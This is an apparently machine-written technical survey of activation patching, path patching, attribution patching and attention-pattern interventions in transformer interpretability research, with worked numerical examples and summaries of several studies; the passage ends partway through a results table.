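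Noise is convenient because it needs no carefully matched prompt, but Zhang and Nanda found that it can give different results from replacing the subject with a similar word. They repeated the experiment in GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of factual prompts. Noise produced a clear peak in recovery around layer 16, and across the settings they tried, its peak was two to five times as high as the one from word replacement. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, however, word replacement gave the sharper result.

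Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model in a state it never encountered in training, and that its mechanisms then stop working normally. Their evidence comes from the three heads that write the missing name in GPT-2 small. On ordinary sentences, these heads give the correct name an average attention weight of 0.58. After a word replacement, they attend just as selectively to the other name, as they should. After noise, they split their attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Zhang and Nanda then restored the values of four earlier heads that guide this attention. Recovery was 1.04 in the run with the replaced word, but only 0.49 in the run with noise.

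This is tentative evidence from one circuit in a small model, but the recommendation to replace words where possible has lasted. The method for auditing patching studies in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) includes checking that the corrupted prompts resemble the model's usual input and measurably change its behaviour. Researchers can still add noise when no replacement has the right number of tokens, but the amount matters a great deal. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, a model can still produce the correct answer with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, which leaves nothing for patching to restore.

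Meng and colleagues also restored several neighbouring MLP layers at once. Zhang and Nanda compared this with patching each layer separately and adding up the effects. For windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the peak effect of joint patching was 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum. An effect found this way should therefore be attributed to the whole window rather than to its central layer.

### Probability or logit difference

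The difference between two logits measures a component's effect more consistently than the probability of the correct answer does. A component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on what the other components have already contributed. Logits add up across components, so a head that contributes 2 gets roughly the same score in either case. The difference is also unaffected by components that raise both logits equally, such as those that only make the next word more likely to be a city.

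Zhang and Nanda showed that measuring a patch's effect by the probability of the correct answer can miss components that work against that answer. GPT-2 small has two heads that lower the logit of the correct name. In one experiment, the probability of that name was already only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so a patch could lower it by at most 0.03. That was barely enough to pass their detection threshold, and only one of the two heads was detected. When a stronger corruption lowered the probability to 0.0005, neither head could be detected using probability, but both could still be detected using logit difference.

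The metric can also change how important a position seems. When Zhang and Nanda patched MLPs during factual recall, using prompts with replaced words, the last token of the subject had 4.33 times as much effect as its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times as much when measured by logit difference. The evidence that models recall facts at the last token of the subject therefore looks much stronger when measured by probability.

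Logit difference can also mislead, because it rises whenever the wrong answer's logit falls, even if the patch has supplied no information about the right one. Suppose a patch in the office example removes the model's preference, so that LD is 0. Recovery is then (0 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.4, although the patch supplied no information about Rome. A researcher can detect this by checking the two logits separately. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing several metrics, since each takes little extra computation once the model has run, and trusting logit difference most where they disagree.

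### Patching in both directions

Either run can be the donor. Copying clean states into the corrupted run is called denoising, and it tests which states are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying corrupted states into the clean run is called noising, and it tests which states are necessary to maintain the behaviour. Both use the same recovery formula, but in noising it measures how much of the damage the patch transfers.

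Heimersheim and Nanda use two simple arrangements to show that the directions are not mirror images. Suppose that heads A and B both pass information to a later component. In an AND arrangement the model answers correctly only if both heads supply the right information, and in an OR arrangement one of them is enough. Patching head A alone then has these effects:

| Arrangement | Clean A in the corrupted run | Corrupted A in the clean run |
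|---|---|---|
| A AND B | No effect, because B is still wrong | The correct answer is lost |
| A OR B | The correct answer returns | No effect, because B is still right |

Patching B alone gives the same results. Someone who only tried denoising would conclude that neither head matters in the AND arrangement, and someone who only tried noising would conclude the same about the OR arrangement. Both arrangements occur in real models. A head and an earlier head whose output it depends on can behave like an AND. Redundant heads, including backup heads that take over when others fail, behave like an OR.

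"Sufficient" and "necessary" have narrow meanings here. In the office example, the state at the final position is nearly sufficient to change the answer to Rome, but only when the model is already completing a sentence about a city. The same state might have no effect in a prompt about cooking. A state is necessary if the behaviour fails when the state is replaced with its value from one particular corrupted prompt, though a different value might not disrupt the behaviour.

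A made-up circuit from the same paper shows how denoising can miss parts of a circuit. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together. Noising finds all four parts (both words, the head and the neuron), while denoising one part at a time finds only the neuron. Restoring the neuron's clean value is enough because that value already reflects what the head did in the clean run. A single successful denoising patch therefore identifies a point the information passes through, but gives little evidence of how it got there.

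To detect an interaction between A and B, a researcher can patch neither, each alone, and both together, then check whether the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) analysed 185 runs and found that patching one state at a time could in principle distinguish between the candidate mechanisms, but often constrained the interaction far more weakly than joint patching did. The paper recommends recording which internal states an experiment reaches before looking at the results, because those states already determine which hypotheses the experiment can separate.

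### Path patching and the indirect-object circuit

An ordinary patch changes everything that depends on the replaced state. If patching head A changes the answer, A may have affected the output directly or through later heads. Path patching restricts the change to one route, such as from head A's output to head B's query. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) describes a simpler precursor under the name severed causal tracing. This method restored a clean state while holding the MLPs at their corrupted values, so that only attention could change in response.

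Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching for heads. Their procedure needs four runs:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and save all states.
2. Run it on the altered prompt and save all states.
3. Run the original prompt with head A's output taken from the altered prompt and the outputs of all other heads frozen at their original values. Record the query that head B would have computed.
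4. Run the original prompt once more, inserting only this recorded query into B, and let everything after it respond normally.

Wang and colleagues used activation patching to explain how GPT-2 small picks the missing name in one type of sentence, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the correct name is "Mary". The model gives the correct name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3% of cases, with an average logit difference of 3.56. For the altered prompts, they replaced the names with three unrelated ones. They then worked backwards from the model's answer.

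Three heads in the last layers directly raise the correct name's logit. From the final position they attend mostly to "Mary", and they copy whatever name they attend to, so Wang and colleagues called them Name Movers. Since these heads would copy "John" just as readily, Wang and colleagues next looked for the reason they attend to "Mary". They used path patching into the Name Movers' queries and found four earlier heads that attend to the second "John" and write a signal to the final position, which makes the Name Movers attend less to that name. When Wang and colleagues patched these four heads, the Name Movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". Other heads, earlier still, detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before.

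The four heads in the middle thus affect the answer by changing what other heads select. Wang and colleagues separated two parts of the heads' signal by patching in outputs from specially constructed sentences. One part identifies the repeated name, and the other gives the position where it first occurred. Reversing the position information alone took the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the wrong name now scored higher than the right one. Randomizing the identity information lowered the logit difference only to 2.45. The signal therefore works mostly by steering other heads away from a position, and less by steering them away from a particular name.

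The complete circuit has 26 heads. When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages that contain no information about the specific names, these 26 still produced 87% of the original logit difference. If the model relies on repetition to rule out a name, then mentioning Mary a second time should cause more errors, and it did. With an extra sentence about Mary, the model scored the wrong name higher in 23.4% of cases, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence was about John.

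The circuit still does not fully explain the model's behavior. Removing all three Name Movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads took their place. Wang and colleagues included the backups in the circuit but still found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, by up to 3.09 in logit difference.

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2023) extended the method to any set of paths, so researchers can test a whole explanation at once. They list the paths that supposedly matter, feed the original text through them, and feed unrelated text through all the others. If the explanation is right, the output should hardly change.

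Researchers tested a well-known account of induction heads, which continue repeated text. For example, after "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", these heads make "athan" likely. In this account, an earlier head marks each token with the token before it. The induction head then attends to a token whose mark matches the current token, and copies it. In a two-layer model without MLPs, these paths explained only 28.2% of the induction heads' effect, on a scale where 0 is no better than assuming that the heads don't matter. This rose to 48.6% when the researchers let other first-layer heads pass on information about the same tokens and dropped the tokens that the account didn't mention. The account described a real mechanism, but evidently not the only one these heads use.

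The main drawback of path patching is the number of paths to test. GPT-2 small has 144 heads but about 9,500 pairs of heads in different layers, and three times as many paths if the query, key and value count separately. Wang and colleagues tested fewer paths by tracing backwards from heads they had already found.

### Attribution patching

Even ordinary patching becomes expensive in large models, because every replaced state needs its own run. In Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, a prompt of 1,024 tokens involves 2.7 billion neuron states, as Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, point out. Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced, estimates the effect of all the patches at once. For each state *a*, it multiplies the difference between the two runs by the gradient of LD:

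$$\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{recipient}} \approx (a_{\text{donor}} - a_{\text{recipient}})\cdot \frac{\partial\, \text{LD}}{\partial a}\bigg|_{a = a_{\text{recipient}}}$$

Attribution patching needs one forward run on each prompt to obtain the states and one backward pass to obtain the gradients for every state. In GPT-2 XL, patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs. Attribution patching takes about as much computation as four runs, which makes it about 30,000 times faster. Edge attribution patching applies a similar formula to the direct paths between components.

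The estimate assumes that LD keeps changing at its initial rate all the way from the recipient's state to the donor's. This works well for small changes. In Nanda's tests on GPT-2 small, the estimates matched real patches well for the outputs of single heads but poorly for the whole residual stream. A residual-stream patch is a large change, and the model also rescales the residual stream before each layer uses it, which distorts the gradient further.

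The gradient can badly underestimate how much a patch changes attention. If only one score changes, the weight on that position follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends. Suppose that a head gives a cue a weight of 0.0025 in the recipient run, and that the patch raises the cue's score by 8. The weight actually rises to 0.88, but the gradient predicts a rise of only 0.02 because the curve is so flat at the starting point. A patch that makes a head start attending to the cue, which may be the very change a researcher is looking for, can therefore appear to do almost nothing. Kramár and colleagues found many such misses among queries and keys in Pythia-12B, an open 12-billion-parameter model. They propose recalculating the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for what comes afterwards, which adds less computation than two forward runs.

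Kramár and colleagues also found that the gradient estimate can miss a component whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a head raises LD by 2 directly and lowers it by 1.8 through later heads, for a total effect of 0.2. If the estimate of the indirect effect is 10% too large, the estimated total is 0.02, a tenth of the true value. To reduce this risk, they repeat the backward pass many times, each time blocking the gradient through a different layer, and average the sizes of the estimates.

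Other researchers have changed the gradient. One popular version averages it over several points between the two inputs, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses this version for its large-scale comparisons. According to *Beyond Patching* (2026), averaging helps where the curve is flat at the starting point but steeper further along. *RelP* (2025) replaces gradients with coefficients from another attribution method, and *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) adds a second-order term to account for how the gradient changes.

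Kramár and colleagues recommend ranking the components with attribution patching and then testing the top candidates with real patches. This second step takes little computation and removes components that only seemed important. Components that attribution patching wrongly ranked low are harder to find, so they suggest patching random groups of the remaining components to put an upper limit on the size of any missed effect.

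Knowing each component's exact effect would still not be enough to identify a circuit. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), which tests whether a few real patches can correct the estimates for the remaining components, notes that accurate estimates for single components do not show that the selected components reproduce the behaviour together. For example, if a behaviour requires both of two heads (an AND arrangement), restoring either one alone has no effect, so even a perfect estimate for each head would be zero.

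## Changing where an attention head looks

Activation patching can trace an answer to the output of one attention head, but patching that output replaces both the head's attention pattern and the values it reads. To find out whether two runs differ in the pattern or in the values, a researcher has to change one and keep the other fixed.

### Two causes of the same output

Suppose a head can read two positions, and each value is simply what that position would add to the logit for "B" at full weight. In the donor run, the pattern is (0.9, 0.1) and the values are (2, −1), so the head adds 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.7. In the recipient run, the pattern is (0.1, 0.9) and the values are (5, −3), so the head adds 0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.2. Combining the patterns and values of the two runs gives four possible outputs:

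| | Recipient's values (5, −3) | Donor's values (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient's pattern (0.1, 0.9) | −2.2 | −0.7 |
| Donor's pattern (0.9, 0.1) | 4.2 | 1.7 |

An output patch changes the head's output from −2.2 to 1.7. If the model's answer changes too, the head matters, but the patch doesn't show why. Another recipient could have the donor's pattern, (0.9, 0.1), and the values (−2, −4). Its output would also be −2.2, and the output patch would again change it to 1.7, even though the head gave each position the same weight in the donor and recipient runs.

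A pattern patch, which applies the donor's pattern to the recipient's values, gives 4.2. Changing where this head looks is therefore enough to switch it from opposing B to supporting it. If the result had stayed near −2.2, the difference between the runs would have been in the values. The result exceeds the donor's own 1.7 because the recipient has a larger value at the first position. A pattern patch can produce an answer that neither run gave, and researchers can design prompts to use this.

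A value patch gives −0.7, so the donor's content weakens the head's opposition to B without reversing it. The total change of 3.9 can't be divided uniquely between pattern and values, because the head multiplies the pattern's weights by the values and the effect of each depends on the other. If the pattern changes first, it accounts for +6.4 and the values for −2.5. If the values change first, they account for +1.5 and the pattern for +2.4.

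### Pattern patches and output patches

*Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (Wu, Hu and Zhang, 2026) compared the two kinds of patch in looped transformers, which run the same layers several times in a row. Every loop uses the same weights, so loops can behave differently only if they receive different states. The researchers trained small models on graphs in which each node points to one next node. Given a starting node, the model had to name the node eight steps away.

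Some of these models had only six loops for the eight steps, and their intermediate predictions advanced at irregular speeds. Wu and colleagues froze the weights of one such model and trained linear maps to adjust the state before one extra loop. With one map, the loop advanced by one step in 99.6% of cases, and with another it advanced by two steps in 98.2%. Each map treats every position separately and cannot look anything up in the graph, so the frozen layers must do the lookup.

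To see how, they patched one head between runs on two different graphs. In the donor run, the model is at node C, and the arrow from C leads to D. In the recipient run, the model is at node A, and the arrow from A leads to B, but the graph also has an arrow from C to E. An output patch should carry over the donor's answer, D. A pattern patch should make the head read the recipient's own entry for C, so the model should answer E.

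The model answered E after 77.8% of pattern patches and D after 80.9% of output patches. Wu and colleagues patched sixteen heads in Ouro-2.6B, a looped language model, on a task about people passing on a letter. The corresponding figures were 71.1% and 93.8%. E was not the answer in either original run, so this kind of effect is hard to explain as general disruption.

They also swapped attention patterns between runs with and without the linear map on the same input. In the graph models, patching the patterns of four heads at the answer position raised one-step accuracy from 39.2% to 61.6%, compared with 99.7% when the map itself was active. The patch closed only about 37% of the gap, so other parts of the state evidently matter too. In Ouro, the model solved 248 of 256 problems with the patched patterns, compared with 251 with the map and none without it. It also solved none with patterns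 from the wrong loop or when only the values were patched.

Wu and colleagues also swapped attention patterns at all positions between the one-step and two-step runs. Putting two-step patterns into one-step runs raised two-step answers from 0.1% to 65.9%, and the reverse swap raised one-step answers from 0.5% to 78.5%. These figures may be lower in other models, because the three graph models were chosen for these tests on the basis that their predictions sometimes advanced by one step and sometimes by two. Still, this is unusually clear evidence that one set of weights can do different things because its heads select different information. Swapping patterns between checkpoints is harder to interpret because the weights differ too.

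### When the pattern is not enough

An older experiment on ordinary language models shows that the right attention patterns do not guarantee the right answer. In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2023) gave models prompts that combined a context, such as a short story, with a question about it. They copied the residual stream at the last position of one prompt, at a middle layer, into a run on a second prompt. When the first prompt asked for the main character's name and the second asked for the season, the model named the main character in the second prompt's story.

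Variengien and Winsor called this request patching because it transfers the question but not the story. It preserved at least 70% of the correct answer's normal probability in 98 of 106 combinations of model and task, with models ranging from GPT-2 small to Llama 2 70B. In the Falcon family, it worked at about the same layers in base and fine-tuned models.

They then tried to get the same result in Pythia-2.8B by changing only the attention patterns. For each recipient prompt, they wrote a reference prompt with the same story but the donor's question. They recorded how every head attended to the story in the reference run and imposed those patterns on the recipient run. The probability of the old answer, the season, fell from 0.51 without any patch to 0.06. The average probability of the new answer, the character's name, was only 0.14, compared with 0.69 after request patching.

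Variengien and Winsor looked for the missing part by measuring each component's direct contribution to the logits. With the imposed patterns, the heads' contributions were on average 9% above their level in the reference run, while the MLPs' were 26% below. After request patching, the heads' contributions were 11% below the reference level and the MLPs' were 5% above. Imposing the patterns therefore reproduced the heads' effects much better than the MLPs'.

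They suspect that the late MLPs could still detect the original question about the season and so worked against an answer that didn't fit it. They did not test this. If they are right, the imposed patterns corrected selection, but readout still depended on the original question.

### Separating queries from keys

An attention pattern can change because the query changes or because the keys do. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026) separated these two causes in Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that processes images as well as text. Each image was a strip of four panels, each showing a shape with a letter inside. The prompt asked for the letter inside one of the shapes.

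The following pair is invented but follows their design. The recipient's image shows a star, a heart, a circle and a plus, in that order, and its prompt asks about the star. The donor's image shows a circle, a plus, a heart and a star, and its prompt asks about the heart. All eight letters are different. The researchers patched attention heads at the word that names the shape, and each kind of patch predicts a letter from a different panel of the recipient's image:

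| What the heads take from the donor | What they then look for | Panel that supplies the letter | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | The heart, in the recipient's layout | Second | 81.0% |
| Image keys | The star, in the donor's layout | Fourth | 83.1% |
| Queries and image keys | The heart, in the donor's layout | Third | 95.0% |
| Image values | The star, in the recipient's layout | First (no change) | 95.4% |

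The queries thus carry the request and the keys carry the layout. Four heads in this model share each set of keys, so replacing the keys would affect all four. Gandikota and colleagues instead recalculated one head's attention scores from the recipient's query and the donor's image keys, leaving the head's values and its scores for the text unchanged. They ranked the heads by patching them one at a time, but the results for queries and for keys each come from patching the best eight together.

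The value patch had no effect because these heads only pass on the location of the chosen panel, which is the same in both images. A second set of heads carries this location to the end of the prompt. Patching the values they read there moved the answer to the donor's panel in 87.5% of cases. A third set uses the location in its queries to find the panel and read the letter. Patching these queries moved the answer to the donor's panel in 74.0% of cases. Patching the image values instead produced the donor's letter from the recipient's own panel in 93.7% of cases.

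The choice of panel is therefore a matter of selection in the first set of heads, but of content in the second.

The experiment also tested heads that earlier work had identified as image-reading heads based on where they attended. The top 100 of these include 23 of the 32 heads in the third set, but patching the queries of all 100 moved the answer in only 64.2% of cases, and patching their image values worked in only 50.0%. A smaller set chosen by the effects of patching it did better on both tests, although the earlier heads were identified on a different task, describing comic strips.

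### Sending attention to a chosen position

Researchers can also impose an attention pattern that the model did not produce in any run. *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does this in a task where the text stays the same and only the model's internal state changes. The prompt lists ten labelled words. The researchers either added a vector representing a concept to the state at one of them or left them all unchanged, and the model had to give the label of the affected word or answer "none". The three models found the right word in 44% to 66% of cases on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten.

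In each model, one or two heads in a single layer had the largest effect on whether the model named the right word. Zou and colleagues called them router heads. These heads attended more from the last position to the token just after the altered word, where earlier heads had presumably moved information about that word.

The researchers then altered one word but directed the router heads' attention to the token after a different word. The model's most common answer became that different word. This happened in all three models, though in Gemma-3-12B the effect was weaker and depended more on the kind of label. Since the researchers had not altered the word the model reported, the heads seem to pass on which word they read, whether or not it was altered.

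Redirecting attention shows what happens if a head attends to a position, but not why it would normally do so. Like random noise, forcing all of a head's attention onto one token may create a state that the model never reaches on its own.

The answer also depends on heads other than the router heads. Zou and colleagues found a group of 32 heads in earlier layers, the gate heads, that strongly affect whether the model names any word. They took the gate heads' outputs from a run with one word altered and the router heads' outputs from a run with a different word altered. Between 38% and 40% of answers named the router heads' word, and 3% to 5% named the gate heads' word.

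For the gate heads, changes in values seem to matter more than changes in attention. The researchers divided the change in each head's output into a part due to changed values and a part due to changed attention to the old values. In the two-position example, these parts are −2.5 for values and 6.4 for attention. In every model, removing the values part reduced accuracy more than removing the attention part. However, the values part also includes the interaction between values and attention, so this comparison may overstate the importance of the values.

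### Blocking attention between parts of a prompt

A researcher can block attention from one part of a prompt to another by setting the relevant attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes those weights zero. Researchers usually credit this method, called attention knockout, to Geva and colleagues' *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023).

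Blocking attention to a position removes information and also raises the weights on the remaining positions, because softmax distributes the freed weight among them. If a head gives three positions weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, blocking the first raises the other two to 0.73 and 0.27.

In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) used blocking to study why the order of a prompt matters. They gave 21 models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, multiple-choice questions about a passage. Average accuracy was 69.26% when the passage came before the question and options, and 54.54% when it came after them.

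Causal masking may explain this. If the options come first, the model computes their states before it reaches the passage, so these states cannot encode, for example, that the passage supports option C. The final position can attend to both the passage and the options in either order, but the option states can contain information about the passage only if the options come last.

When the options come before the passage, positions in the passage can attend to them, so a sentence's states could record which option it supports. Ok and Lee's conclusion that the model must compare the options with the passage entirely at the final position is therefore too strong. Still, the models seem to make little use of this route, since accuracy with the options first was nearly the same as with no passage.

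Ok and Lee tested their explanation in both directions. With the passage first, they blocked the options' attention to it, and average accuracy fell from 69.26% to 42.46%. With the passage last, they replaced the options' states, from the middle layers on, with those from the run where the passage came first. Accuracy rose from 54.54% to 60.49%, which closes about 40% of the gap. The changes vary a great deal between models, as these averages over four datasets, in percentage points, show:

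| Model | Blocking, base | Blocking, post-trained | Patching, base | Patching, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −6.4 | −10.4 | +0.6 | +1.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −13.3 | −14.1 | −0.9 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −16.3 | −15.2 | −0.4 | −5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −29.1 | −32.2 | +0.6 | −3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −46.5 | −46.3 | +9.1 | +9.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −51.8 | −51.1 | +6.7 | +6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −30.7 | −29.9 | +13.6 | +12.7 |
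| Gemma-2-2B | −7.4 | −11.2 | +12.8 | +14.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −13.9 | −13.4 | −2.8 | +5.8 |

Ok and Lee tested only one version of each of three Qwen3 models. Blocking lowered accuracy by 32.6 points in the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 42.6 in the one with 1.7 billion and 48.3 in the one with 4 billion. Patching raised accuracy by 14.9, 14.5 and 16.6 points, respectively.

In Ok and Lee's results for individual models, the drops from blocking average 40 points for Qwen, 13 for Llama and 11 for Gemma. These results don't support the paper's text, which reports similar drops in all three families, between 25 and 28 points.

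The Qwen drops also look too large to come only from missing information. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the base Qwen2.5-3B model scored 97.8% with the passage first and 93.3% with it last. With attention blocked, it scored 24.5%, about chance for four options. When the passage comes last, the option states contain nothing about it, yet the model still answers nearly all of the questions, so the block must have disrupted something else. The freed attention weight may have gone to positions that normally receive less.

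Patching lowered accuracy in 6 of the 21 models, including 4 of the 6 Llama models. There is therefore good evidence that better option states improve the answer in most Qwen and Gemma models, but hardly any evidence of this in Llama models.

Two other results, obtained without changing any internal states, support the explanation. Repeating the options after the passage raised average accuracy by 8.2 points, more than patching did. In Flan-T5, whose encoder lets every position attend to later text as well as earlier text, the order of the prompt made a difference of only 2.3 points. Ok and Lee also point to BERT and similar models, where order made almost no difference, but these models scored between 21% and 24%, no better than guessing, so they could not have shown an effect of order.

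Post-training did not change this limitation much. Across nine pairs of models, putting the options first lowered scores by 14.7 points for base models and 14.1 for post-trained models. Both versions have the same causal mask, which prevents the tokens in an option from attending to later text regardless of further training.

### Why a head attends where it does

Changing a pattern can show that it matters, but not why the head produced it. In 2025, Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced query-key attributions, which break an attention score into parts that people can interpret. They first describe the residual stream at each position as a sum of features. These are directions found by a separately trained network, a sparse autoencoder, and many of them correspond to a recognizable concept. A score is the product of a query and a key, so it becomes a sum over pairs of features, one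 at the reading position *i* and one at the position *j* that it reads:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}}\sum_{f,g} a_f(i)\,a_g(j)\,(u_f W_Q)\cdot(u_g W_K) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

Here *a<sub>f</sub>(i)* is the strength of feature *f* at position *i*, and *u<sub>f</sub>* is its direction. Each pair of features can raise or lower the score.

In one of their examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku has to choose the year World War II ended from 1776, 1945 and 1865. Some heads attend to the tokens of the right option and carry its letter, B, to the end of the prompt. A feature for correct answers is active on those tokens. It raises the heads' attention scores there by interacting with a constant term in the query and with query features that indicate a multiple-choice answer is due. These heads therefore tend to attend to correct answers even without a multiple-choice question, and do so more strongly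 when there is one.

In another example, Kamath and colleagues asked the model whether a banana is yellow. One group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and another group does so when they don't. They weakened a feature for yellow and strengthened one for red in the input to these heads' queries. The first group's attention to "banana" fell, the second group's rose, and the model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No". They found no clear evidence that the model first retrieves a banana's colour and then compares it with the one in the question.

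This kind of intervention may need to cover many heads. In a test of how Haiku repeats a name, Kamath and colleagues had to change the keys for roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many. They suspect that later heads normally compensate by starting to attend to the name.

Query-key attributions explain a head's attention scores but not its attention weights, because the weight on each position also depends on the scores of the other positions. To explain why a head attends to one position, a researcher must therefore also explain why it does not attend to the others. The method gives the scores for every position, but researchers still have to search by hand for the interactions that keep attention away from the other positions.

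### Harmful intent and attention to the correct answer

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) applied this method to study why Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes gives wrong answers to questions it can answer. The researchers wrote 129 questions with two answer options each, and the model answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement that the user intended to use the answer to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%. This is close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the model was not consistently choosing the wrong option.

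They considered three explanations, which correspond roughly to encoding, readout and selection. The first is that the statement changes which option the model represents as correct. But the feature for correct answers, although weaker overall, was still stronger on the right option in about 93% of cases. The second is that the heads that select answers still favour the right option, and a later layer reverses the choice. The heads would then still attend more to the right option, but their attention to it fell until the two options received similar amounts, and the wrong one often received slightly more. This fits the third explanation, that the statement changes where these heads attend.

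The researchers traced this fall to an interaction between harm-detecting features on the key side and a feature associated with refusal on the query side. In a typical answer-selecting head, the interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs of features, so it strongly lowered the attention score. The refusal feature hardly interacted with the feature for correct answers. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so lowering both options' scores equally would not have changed their relative weights. The interaction must therefore have lowered the correct option's score more.

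To test this account, the researchers counteracted the interaction inside the model. Attention moved back towards the right options, and accuracy rose to 93%. They got the same result when they changed only how some middle-layer heads compute attention, which is good evidence that selection caused most of the errors. An intervention on the harm-detecting side of the interaction gave less consistent results, and Anthropic presents the study as preliminary.

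The base model still answered all 129 questions correctly when the statement was present. The post-trained version behaves very differently on the same text, and most of its errors come from where certain heads attend. Anthropic did not report how the corresponding heads attend in the base model, and it is not known whether post-training created the interaction or extended an existing one.

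## The same patching experiment run on many models

Researchers can check whether a patching result holds beyond one model by repeating the experiment in others. They give every model the same pair of prompts, patch states from one run into the other, and record which positions, layers and heads change the answer when patched. They then compare these causal results across models. They patch states only within a model, so the models can have any size or layout.

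Researchers compare depth across models as a fraction of the total number of layers, because layer 20 is near the end of a 24-layer model but in the first quarter of an 80-layer one. Logits also vary in size between models, so researchers report a proportion, such as recovery, instead of the raw change.

Whether a repeated experiment can tell differences in encoding, selection and readout apart depends on what the researchers patch in each model.

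### One changed answer in 22 models

Armstrong ran this kind of experiment on 22 models (19 post-trained and three base) from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each conversation contains two yes/no questions about the same subject, such as "Is chess a sport?" followed by "Is chess mainly a hobby?" Each conversation has two versions, which differ only in whether the model's own first answer is Yes or No. The 120 subjects are activities, foods, animals and social groups, and each has six questions, which gives 30 ordered pairs per subject and 3,600 in total. In the main version of the experiment, the system prompt (the instructions placed before a conversation) tells the model to answer as a randomly selected adult taking an opinion survey.

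The effect of the first answer on the second is called the coupling of the two questions:

$$\kappa(q_1,q_2) = \ell(q_2 \mid \text{first answer Yes}) - \ell(q_2 \mid \text{first answer No}), \qquad \ell = \log\frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{No})}$$

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.8 on the second question after a first Yes, and 0.5 after a first No, the log-odds are 1.39 and 0, and the coupling is the difference, 1.39. Positive coupling means that the first answer makes the same answer more likely on the second question, and negative coupling means that it makes the same answer less likely. Negative coupling can be reasonable, since someone who has just called chess a sport may be less willing to call it mainly a hobby. The share of pairs with positive coupling ranged from 12% in one model to 100% in another.

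To see how a model stores its first answer, Armstrong computed a direction for each question by taking the residual stream at the answer token in the Yes version and subtracting the same state in the No version. Pairs of questions with more similar directions tended to have more positive coupling, with rank correlations between 0.43 and 0.85 on subjects held out from the earlier steps. Correcting for similar wording reduced these correlations but did not eliminate them.

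Averaging these directions gives one direction per model. Armstrong removed it by setting every state's component along it to a typical value, at all positions and throughout the layers where later positions read the answer. This left at most 17% of the coupling in any model, while removing a random direction from the post-trained models left at least 75%. Within each model, the direction is shared across topics, from chess to politicians, but the experiment does not show that one model's direction corresponds to another's.

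The shared direction probably represents more than the earlier answer, because removing it also changed how some models answered a single question with no earlier answer in the conversation. Even when the removal skipped the first token, the usual attention sink, Qwen3-4B kept only 66% of its answers to such questions and Qwen3-1.7B only 60%. Sixteen of the 19 post-trained models kept at least 90%. In the two Qwen models, the direction seems to carry part of a general tendency to say yes or no.

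### How models respond to their earlier answer

The layers at which later positions read the first answer differ between model families. Armstrong patched the answer token's state from the Yes version into the No version, one layer at a time. In the Qwen models, the patch reproduced nearly all of the coupling until 35–65% of depth, after which the share fell steeply. In the Llama, Gemma and Mistral models, the share began to fall at 15–30% of depth and declined gradually. Later positions in these models therefore start reading the answer earlier and read it over a wider range of layers.

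To find the heads responsible for the coupling, Armstrong ranked heads with attribution patching on half of the subjects, then replaced the outputs of the top ten on the other half. In the three smallest post-trained models, these ten heads accounted for 106% to 144% of the coupling. A share above 100% means that other heads shift the answer in the opposite direction. The top ten accounted for 41% to 79% in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, 40% in the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 28% in the 72-billion-parameter Qwen. Ten random heads accounted for at most 10% in any model.

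Armstrong concludes that larger models spread this work over more heads. That is probably partly right, but using the same number of heads for every model exaggerates the trend. Ten heads are about 3% of the 336 in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 0.2% of the 5,120 in Qwen2.5-72B. The share also doesn't decline steadily with size. In the Qwen2.5 family, it is 41% at 7 billion parameters and about 60% at 14 and 32 billion.

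A base model and its post-trained version have the same number of heads, so comparing them avoids this problem. The last column of this table comes from a further test. Armstrong moved the answer token's state in the No version a fixed distance along the shared direction, towards Yes, and the column gives the share of questions for which this made "Yes" less likely as the second answer.

| Model | Pairs with positive coupling | Coupling carried by top ten heads | Questions with a reversed response |
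|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B base | 93% | 124% | 0% |
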